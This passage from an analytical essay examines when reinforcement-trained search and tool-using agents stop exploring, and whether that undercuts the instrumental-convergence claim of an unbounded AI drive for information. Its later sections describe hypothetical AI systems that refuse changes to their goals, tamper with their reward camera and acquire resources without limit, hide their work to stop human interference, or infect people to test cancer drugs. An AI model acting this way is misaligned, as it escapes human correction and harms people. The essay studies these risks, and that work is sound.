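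Agents trained by reinforcement learning did this in 35.3% of records. The figure for Qwen2.5-7B without such training was 63.1%, so training appears to have reduced the fault without removing it. The share of records in which an agent found good evidence but gave no answer rose from 3.0% to 8.5%. (An appendix gives 76.5% for trained agents that answered before the evidence was sufficient. This is hard to reconcile with the main result, whereas the appendix's separate figures for the four trained agents average about 36%.)

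These early answers were usually wrong. Trained agents were right 8.4% of the time when they answered without supporting evidence and 31.6% when they had good evidence. Another search might not have helped, though, because the harder questions may also have poorer search results.

The 35.3% may also leave out some premature answers, because the language model that rated whether results were sufficient received the search query and its results but not the original question. If a question requires two facts, results that supply only the first could be rated sufficient.

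Shao et al. and Zhang et al. would also score some behaviour in opposite ways. If an agent gives up on a source that isn't working and answers from memory, doing so counts as overconfident under Shao et al.'s definition and correct under Zhang et al.'s. Neither definition is right in every case, because whether the agent should give up depends on how likely the source is to recover and how reliable the agent's memory is.

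Search-R1 appears in both studies. Among the trained agents, it had the lowest rate of overconfident answers (22.6%) and the highest rate of failing to answer despite good evidence (18.7%). These results, together with its behaviour when tools fail, make it hard to describe the agent as either exploring too much or too little, because it makes both kinds of error.

### Teaching an agent to stop on content

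In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained models specifically to decide when to stop. Their medical task used simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. After each question and answer, a separate model attempted a diagnosis several times, which showed how much the conversation had revealed so far.

The researchers looked for an exchange that raised the rate of correct diagnosis by at least 50%. They labelled the conversation up to and including that exchange "stop". They replaced the last exchange with a less helpful one, so that the rate fell below 30%, and labelled the altered version "continue". The two conversations were equally long and nearly identical, so a model could tell them apart only by the decisive fact. A language model wrote an explanation for each label, and the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the labels and explanations.

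For comparison, they trained the same model on an equal number of ordinary labelled examples. In three example conversations, the model trained on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had said. The original model rarely stopped. The model trained on pairs tended to stop when a decisive fact appeared. On new medical cases, it made more correct diagnoses than a rule that stopped after a fixed number of questions, set to match the model's average. The model trained on ordinary examples did little better than that rule. On skin conditions, which were not in the training data, the model trained on pairs had a smaller advantage over the rule, and the one trained on ordinary examples did worse than the rule.

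Ordinary examples can teach a model to rely on conversation length because longer conversations usually contain more information. During training, length predicts the correct label well enough that the model need not learn which content matters. The experiment is strong evidence about learning from labelled examples. It is less direct evidence about reinforcement learning, though a reward that depends mainly on the final answer also leaves the model free to rely on length.

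The written explanations had a mixed effect. Liu and colleagues tested whether the models could tell the original conversations from the altered ones. The untrained model was right 56.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. Training on pairs without explanations raised this to 84.9%, while training on pairs with explanations raised it only to 66.3%. The researchers suspect that the model trained without explanations overfitted to this kind of example, but their evidence is a small follow-up test with wide margins of error.

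In the mathematical task, the information came from the model's own reasoning. Liu and colleagues divided the solutions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model into stages and trained it to stop where answering immediately worked better than reasoning further. On a set of competition problems from 2025, the trained model solved more problems than the original and wrote less. However, the "continue" examples here were earlier parts of the same solutions and therefore shorter, so the model could have learned to use length as a cue for stopping. Further reinforcement learning made the reasoning slightly longer without improving accuracy.

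### Why free searches give little reason to stop

Suppose an agent would answer correctly with probability *p* now and *p′* after one more search. If its reward depends only on the final answer, another search is worthwhile whenever *p′* exceeds *p*, however slightly. For an ideal agent, *p′* is never lower than *p*, so the agent has no reason to stop before the deadline. If each search carries a penalty *c*, another search is worthwhile only if *p′* − *p* exceeds *c*.

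If gathering information carries no penalty, an agent can rationally keep searching until nothing relevant is left to learn. Real language models do have some reason to stop sooner, because extra text can mislead them and a long search can exceed the amount of text they can handle. These pressures are indirect and may be weak.

This matches how several research groups describe their agents. *LightSearcher* (2025) attributes excessive searching to training that pushes agents to maximise accuracy. Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, argue that a reward for the final answer gives little guidance about the decisions along the way, so agents may search too much or stop too soon. During training, they told the agent to stop after several unhelpful results, or to continue if recent results had been useful, and gradually withdrew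 these messages. A 3-billion-weight model averaged 41.1% accuracy when trained with the messages and 38.0% without them. The agent searched more at the end of training than at the start, so the improvement did not come simply from searching less.

Rewarding an agent for its answer can still teach it to search well. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025), adding a reward for finding relevant documents lowered final performance. Tool use can also fall during training. *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) reports that an agent's use of image tools dropped from 0.63 calls per example to between 0.10 and 0.12, and describes the pressure against unnecessary calls as implicit. The agent may have become more selective, or it may have needed the tools less as it improved.

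Some designers reward agents for searching more. *LexiHorizon* (2026) increases the reward for a correct answer by 0.5% for each tool call, up to 30 calls, to encourage the agent to try different search terms. The bonus applies only if the answer earns some reward, but an agent that finds the answer on its first search would still earn more by making another 29 calls.

### Charging for searches during training

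Other researchers train agents with a reward that penalises tool use. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes one such method, OTC-PO, which also rewards correct answers. It compares the number of calls in each attempt with the fewest the model made in any of its correct attempts. *CARE-PO* (2026) points out that this standard shifts as the model changes. The standard also comes from the luckiest successful attempt, and an agent can't know in advance which attempt will be lucky.

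*SAAS* (2026) varies the search penalty by question. If the model can answer without searching, the method penalises every search. If the model needs to search, the method penalises only searches beyond the fewest used in a correct attempt. It applies no penalty when the need is unclear. This comes closer to penalising useless information than a flat penalty per search would, though the penalty still depends on what worked in hindsight.

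Training can reduce the number of tool calls without lowering accuracy. *AdaTIR* (2026) trained models to adjust their tool use to the difficulty of mathematical problems, and cut calls by 22.1% to 97.6%. On a set of school-level problems, calls fell from 0.83 to 0.02 per problem while accuracy rose by 1.8%. But the trained models also did better without tools. They had learned to solve more of the problems themselves, so the drop in calls is not evidence that they had become better at judging when to stop.

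Penalizing tool use can also suppress useful searches. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training may lead an agent to avoid tools altogether, much as some of Lange and Sprekeler's small networks never learned to explore.

Even when searching is penalized, an agent needs a reasonable estimate of what another search would add. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) found that language-model agents did not act optimally in simple tasks that penalized exploration, whether they were prompted or trained with reinforcement learning. Agents given explicit estimates of the uncertainties balanced performance against the penalty better.

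## Does stopping undercut the claim of an unbounded drive for information?

Evidence that agents stop exploring counts against instrumental convergence only if proponents of the thesis claim that agents would never stop. Most of what they have written about information is more cautious.

### What proponents claim

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that agents will tend to value "many kinds of information" as a means to their goals, but that information is worth nothing to an agent if it will never affect any of the agent's decisions. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own, and if knowledge takes time, effort or storage, the agent may prefer to have less. Bostrom compares this to a sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

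Bostrom writes about the unlimited acquisition of physical resources. Once an agent can build space probes that copy themselves, further expansion takes so little effort that even a slight benefit could justify it. The agent could use the extra resources to calculate better plans or build stronger defences. In this part of the argument, gathering information is one possible use of resources, not a separate, unlimited goal.

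Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, is less guarded. Omohundro argues that a robot whose only goal is to win chess games would have an "exploration drive", a tendency to search for more resources, including in space. It would also try to get information by trading, spying, breaking in and building better sensors. But Omohundro adds that a rational agent would divide its resources so that the last unit spent on each part of itself contributed equally to its goal. The robot would therefore stop buying sensors when it could win more games by spending the same money on faster processors. This rule limits how much the robot spends on information at any one time, but not the total over its lifetime.

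Tarsney proves a version of the claim for free information. Free information never removes an option and may add one, because the agent can let its choice depend on what it learns. An agent with randomly chosen goals is therefore at least as likely to accept free information as to refuse it. But Tarsney notes that information is almost never completely free, and the proof does not show how much an agent would give up to get it.

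Yudkowsky and Soares expect exploration to end. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reject the hope that a superintelligent AI would share human curiosity. People enjoy finding things out, but an agent could instead decide what to investigate by estimating the value of the information, even when it has no obvious use. If it had noticed that odd patches of ground sometimes hide something valuable, it could investigate them whenever that took few resources, without enjoying it. They consider this the most likely outcome, but not a certain one.

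Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an agent that controls a billion galaxies and wants to eat as much tasty cheesecake as possible. The agent might spend a million years and one whole galaxy trying every plausible kind, then switch permanently to making the best one once it expected almost no further improvement. They still think superintelligence is extremely dangerous, even if it eventually stops exploring.

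### The objection from satiation

The evidence in earlier sections suggests the following argument against an unbounded drive:

1. An agent that explores only for the sake of later reward has no reason to continue once further information is worth less than what it would give up to get it.
2. In a fixed task with discounted rewards, an ideal agent eventually reaches that point.
3. Training on reward produces agents that explore and stop in roughly the same way.
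4. Advanced AI systems will learn to explore through similar training and will face similar conditions.
5. Advanced AI systems will therefore stop exploring, so they will have no unbounded drive for information.

A meta-trained network can seem curious when it gives up reward early on to investigate something, even if it places no value on information itself. An agent that explores now may also stop later. Lange and Sprekeler's networks tried the uncertain lever and then settled on one lever.

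The full conclusion needs more support than this. An agent that has stopped exploring might still value information, but less than the reward from its best option. The third premise is also well supported only for small networks on familiar tasks. Language-model agents are a closer guide to advanced systems, and many of them settled too early or kept querying a search tool they had judged useless.

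Even if all its premises were true, the objection would defeat only the strong reading of the claim, that exploration never ends. Bostrom's account predicts that an agent will stop exploring when more information is no longer worth the effort of getting it. Defenders of the strong reading can reply that the conditions under which agents stop may not apply to advanced AI.

### New tasks bring new questions

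One reply is that each new task restarts the need for information. Wang and colleagues' agent has to find the good lever again in every episode. A system given an endless series of unfamiliar tasks might never finish gathering information, even if it stopped exploring promptly in each one.

How much this matters depends on what the agent can remember and how often tasks repeat. Suppose every task belongs to one of 1,000 equally common kinds, and the agent can recognise the kind immediately. It needs to investigate only the kinds it hasn't met before. On average, it will have met about 632 of them after 1,000 tasks and 993 after 5,000, so it will rarely need to investigate again. Agents that share their experience need to explore even less, because each can use what the others have discovered. If tasks never repeat and teach the agent nothing about later ones, it will need to keep investigating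 for as long as it gets new tasks.

The reply rebuts the claim that a capable agent will one day have no use for new information. But it supports only a recurring need, and each task limits what the agent needs to know. An assistant may look up a train timetable for every new journey, forever, without tending to look up more than the journey requires. The argument for a drive that grows also requires the agent to have very large goals.

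### Large goals and long horizons

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent sent to fetch a coffee would need to survive only until it had done so. An agent with a broad final goal would have intermediate goals on a much larger scale and over a much longer time. The same should be true of information. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, notes that long-term investments are less valuable to an agent with a short time horizon or goals that take few resources to fulfil.

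A longer horizon added few probes in the noisy-lever example, but that agent had only one uncertain option. An agent with an unlimited supply of new options behaves differently, as a simplified version of the cheesecake example shows. Suppose the quality of each new recipe is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent has *N* servings left. It can return to the best recipe it has tried at any time.

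If that recipe falls short of perfect by a small amount *x*, trying another loses the agent just under 0.5 on the current serving. The new recipe has a probability of *x* of being better, and then it is better by *x*/2 on average. Trying it therefore adds about *x*²/2 to the expected quality of each later serving. The agent should continue as long as

$$\frac{N x^2}{2}>\frac{1}{2},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad x>\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

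An agent with *N* servings needs about √*N* attempts on average to find a recipe good enough to end its search. With a million servings, it would try about 1,000 recipes, using 0.1% of its servings. With a trillion, it would try about a million, using 0.0001%. As the number of servings grows, exploration takes up a smaller share of them, but the agent tries more recipes in total.

"Unbounded" can mean that an agent's search never ends, or that no fixed amount of exploration would be enough for every agent. Only the second meaning applies here, because the search ends for any particular number of servings, but a larger goal can always justify more exploration. Under this reply, exploration does stop, but much of the concern remains. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, a galaxy is only one billionth of what the agent controls, but it would still matter to anyone living there.

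Discounting the future need not limit how much information an agent seeks, even though it is the reason an ideal agent sometimes gives up on a good lever. Bostrom makes a similar argument about expansion. An agent that discounts the future gives little weight today to resources it would gain in 100 million years, but it discounts the resources needed to launch a probe at that time by the same factor. In the same way, discounting can make an agent give up on an old question, but if equally valuable new questions keep arising, the agent will have just as good a reason to investigate each of them.

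Bostrom also says that an agent would place a very high value on improving its own thinking if its goals were fairly unbounded and it were in a position to become the first superintelligence and gain a decisive advantage. These conditions make the claim much narrower than one about almost all agents.

### Doubt that never disappears

A modest goal might also lead to endless investigation if the agent can never be certain that it has succeeded. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could test repeatedly whether they meet the specification and acquire more resources for further tests. The agent would learn less from each test than from the one before, but it would continue as long as no other action had a higher expected value.

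Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes a similar argument about the enchanted broomstick in Disney's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". The broomstick has to fill a cauldron and can earn no extra credit once it is full. But its camera or memory might be faulty, so it can never be certain that the cauldron is full. Another bucket always makes this slightly more probable, so the broomstick keeps adding water and floods the workshop.

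Whether the agent ever stops depends on the resources each check uses. Suppose the agent with the paperclips is 99% sure that it has succeeded. Each check finds and repairs nine faults in ten, which cuts the remaining doubt to a tenth, and uses resources worth one millionth of the value of the goal. The first check raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, which is worth 9,000 times the resources it uses. The fourth adds nine millionths, which is still worthwhile. A fifth would add only nine tenths of a millionth, so the agent stops after four.

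Planning several more checks together wouldn't help. The remaining doubt is now one in a million, so even removing all of it would gain no more than the price of a single check. At other prices, the results are:

| Price of a check, as a share of the goal's value | Number of checks | Doubt remaining |
|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One millionth | 4 | 1 in a million |
| One billionth | 7 | 1 in a billion |
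| One trillionth | 10 | 1 in a trillion |
| Nothing | The agent never stops | Approaches zero |

An agent can therefore stop checking even though some uncertainty always remains. Even a tiny fixed penalty per check stops it quickly, and making the penalty a thousand times smaller adds only three more checks.

The agent can make many more checks if doubt falls more slowly. Suppose the first check reduces doubt to half its original level, the second to a third, the third to a quarter, and so on. With a penalty of one millionth per check, the agent would still stop, but only after 99 checks and nearly 25 times as many resources.

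Each check might also take fewer resources as the agent's technology improves, as Bostrom expects for acquiring resources in space. Exploration can then continue indefinitely despite steeply falling returns, but only if the resources needed per check fall quickly enough. In the original example, if each check took half as many resources as the last, the agent would stop after six. If each took a tenth as many, the resources needed would fall as fast as the benefit, and the agent would never stop.

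### Where a price could come from

The most serious gap in the objection from satiation is that the theoretical results on stopping depend largely on reward the agent gives up by probing. In a bandit, that is the reward it could have earned from a better lever. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips gives up nothing by probing once it has made them. Its owner may pay a lot for electricity, but that expense doesn't affect the agent's goal. The results therefore offer little reassurance that such an agent would stop.

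An agent might still have a reason to stop if it has other goals that need the same resources, or if its designers make it count the resources it uses. Checking may also be risky. If each inspection had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the paperclips for good, the risk would have the same effect as a penalty of one millionth per inspection. People who objected to the agent's activities could create a similar risk by threatening to take the paperclips away, but the threat could also give the agent a reason to work in secret or stop them from interfering.

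Another solution is to give the agent a standard of success that it can meet. Arbital suggests having the broomstick accept any plan with an expected value of at least 95% of the maximum. The paperclip agent would have met this standard before its first check. Arbital's *Mild optimization* warns that such a rule lets an agent stop without requiring it to, because a plan that uses vast resources to reach 99.999999% also meets the standard.

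In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that an agent often has no use for extreme resources, because whether an action promotes a goal depends on the alternative. Having a million dollars helps someone buy a stick of gum from the corner shop if they would otherwise have nothing, but not if they would otherwise have one dollar. The same distinction applies to information, since the shopper needs to know whether the shop is open but not how its supply chain works.

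A defender of Bostrom could answer, as in the paperclip argument, that the million dollars does help a little, because the shopper might drop the single dollar or find that the price has risen. But Sharadin also suspects that such reasons are usually very weak, and the calculation above supports this. After four checks, another check is worth less than one millionth as much as the agent's goal. A reason that weak determines what the agent does only when nothing counts against it. Bostrom describes endless testing only where the agent has no better alternative, so he and Sharadin disagree less about the paperclip case than they seem to.

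### Habits without a stopping rule

These replies all concern agents that act as if they had calculated the value of information. A trained agent may instead learn a habit of investigating because it worked during training, without learning when to stop. In the noisy-lever example, the same habit can make an agent explore too much where good levers are rare and too little where they are common.

*Instrumental convergence*, a reference article on the forum LessWrong, explains why an ideal agent would have no such habit. Someone who wants to travel buys a plane ticket for the journey. They don't need a separate urge to buy tickets whether or not they have anywhere to go. The article acknowledges that some ways of developing AI might produce agents that value such intermediate steps for their own sake.

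*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. In new settings with plenty of keys, the agent collected keys and ignored the chests. An agent could learn to collect information in the same way if it always needed information to earn a reward in training. Thorstad replies that the agent was very simple and that a modern language model can explain why collecting keys would be a mistake. That is a good reason not to assume that advanced systems would fail in the same way, but a model that can explain a mistake may still make it. In earlier experiments, language models identified the right lever and pulled another, or judged a search tool useless and kept using it.

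*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a simple example in which an AI system's learned reward mixes what people ultimately want with what they value only as a step towards it. In some environments, even a small amount of this mixing leads to very bad results by people's own standards. The example doesn't show how often training produces such mixing.

An agent that values information for itself can keep checking for ever if it values the act of looking, but not if it values learning about a fixed set of facts. Suppose the agent with the paperclips gets a small internal reward for every check, whatever the result. If that reward is larger than the one millionth it loses per check, it never stops. Now suppose the reward depends on how much the agent learns, measured in bits, and that one bit is worth as much to it as the entire goal. It would stop after six checks instead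 of four, because once it was nearly certain, further checks would teach it almost nothing.

### When a habit is a drive

Whether too much exploration amounts to a drive depends partly on the definition. Omohundro uses the word for tendencies that an agent will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. Under that definition, a habit of searching could qualify, even if the agent only repeated the same query. Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests a psychological urge. He notes that people don't usually have a drive to fill out their tax returns, even though almost everyone has a reason to do it.

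A more useful standard for the claim about AI risk is whether the agent would give up reward for information it couldn't use, and whether it would find new ways to get information if its usual method stopped working. An agent that repeats a familiar search might waste resources, but it is less dangerous than one that makes new plans to gather information. The experiment with the failed search tool did not test whether the agents would look for another source, so it is little evidence of a drive by this standard.

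A more capable agent might also correct the habit. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a basic drive to explore could well replace that drive with a calculation of what information is worth, since this would leave more resources for its other goals. But they also argue that an AI that only wanted to make titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wants happiness, because the change would lead to fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that wanted information for its own sake would refuse to become one that didn't.

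These arguments are consistent if they apply to different agents. An agent that explores out of habit but cares only about other things has a reason to remove the habit, while one that values exploration itself has a reason to keep it. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for the second kind, noting that an AI rewarded early in training for exploring at random might develop its own desires related to information. A trainer who adds an exploration bonus because ordinary rewards are too rare could therefore create an agent to which the satiation objection does not apply.

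### How much information, and from whom

Whether an agent eventually stops exploring is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. An agent could reread its own files forever and do little harm. Another could do more harm by breaking into a single medical database, even if it found what it needed and never explored again.

Thorstad quotes a more extreme example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. People ask a superintelligent AI to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it reads all the biomedical literature and proposes millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it gives every living person tumours so that it can test the compounds. This inquiry has a natural end, since the AI could stop once it found a cure, but by then it would already have harmed everyone.

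Thorstad doubts that an advanced AI would interpret its instructions so crudely. When he put a version of the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, it refused to infect people and said it would aim to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. This is evidence that a language model can understand the limits people leave unstated, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent would do over a long task.

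Thorstad also separates three claims that people often combine: that something would help agents achieve many goals, that agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to a degree that would be catastrophic for humanity. For example, money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, even with no chance of being caught. An agent may likewise leave useful information alone because it also cares about privacy or the law. This criticism is broader than the objection from satiation because it applies even while information is still useful. To answer it, proponents would have to show that an agent would disregard everything else to get that information.

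Defenders of the claim can reasonably reply that an agent may still be dangerous after it stops exploring. An article in The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, describes an agent whose reward depends on a number on a box, which it sees through a camera. The agent doesn't know whether its reward follows the number on the box or the number the camera sees. To find out, it puts a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the paper, so one experiment settles the question. The agent then tries to make sure the camera always sees the highest number, and it can always use more energy to protect the camera from damage or interference.

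This agent stops exploring but keeps acquiring resources without limit. The example depends on several strong assumptions, including that the agent plans far ahead and can gain enough power to overcome human resistance. But it shows that limiting exploration does not by itself limit acquisition. Knowing exactly how to get its reward could make the agent more dangerous. An agent that knows when to stop exploring is also more likely to survive and remain capable than the agents that Cohen and colleagues studied, which have to keep trying everything forever.

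How far an agent would go to get information also depends on its circumstances. Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence is a better guide to behaviour if an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. In a world with many powerful actors, seeking power is risky and means giving up other things the agent may want. The same should be roughly true of seeking information. An agent that others can detect and punish has more to lose by spying than one that nobody can stop, so it could choose to ask permission even if its desire for information is just as strong.

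Designers can make an agent stop exploring sooner by penalising it, for example for each search or each hour. But the agent will cut back only on what the penalty covers. In Russell's example, the AI experiments on people because that is the fastest way to find a cure, so a larger penalty for time would make the method more attractive. To protect people, the penalty would have to include the harm done to them, which is much harder to measure than the number of searches.
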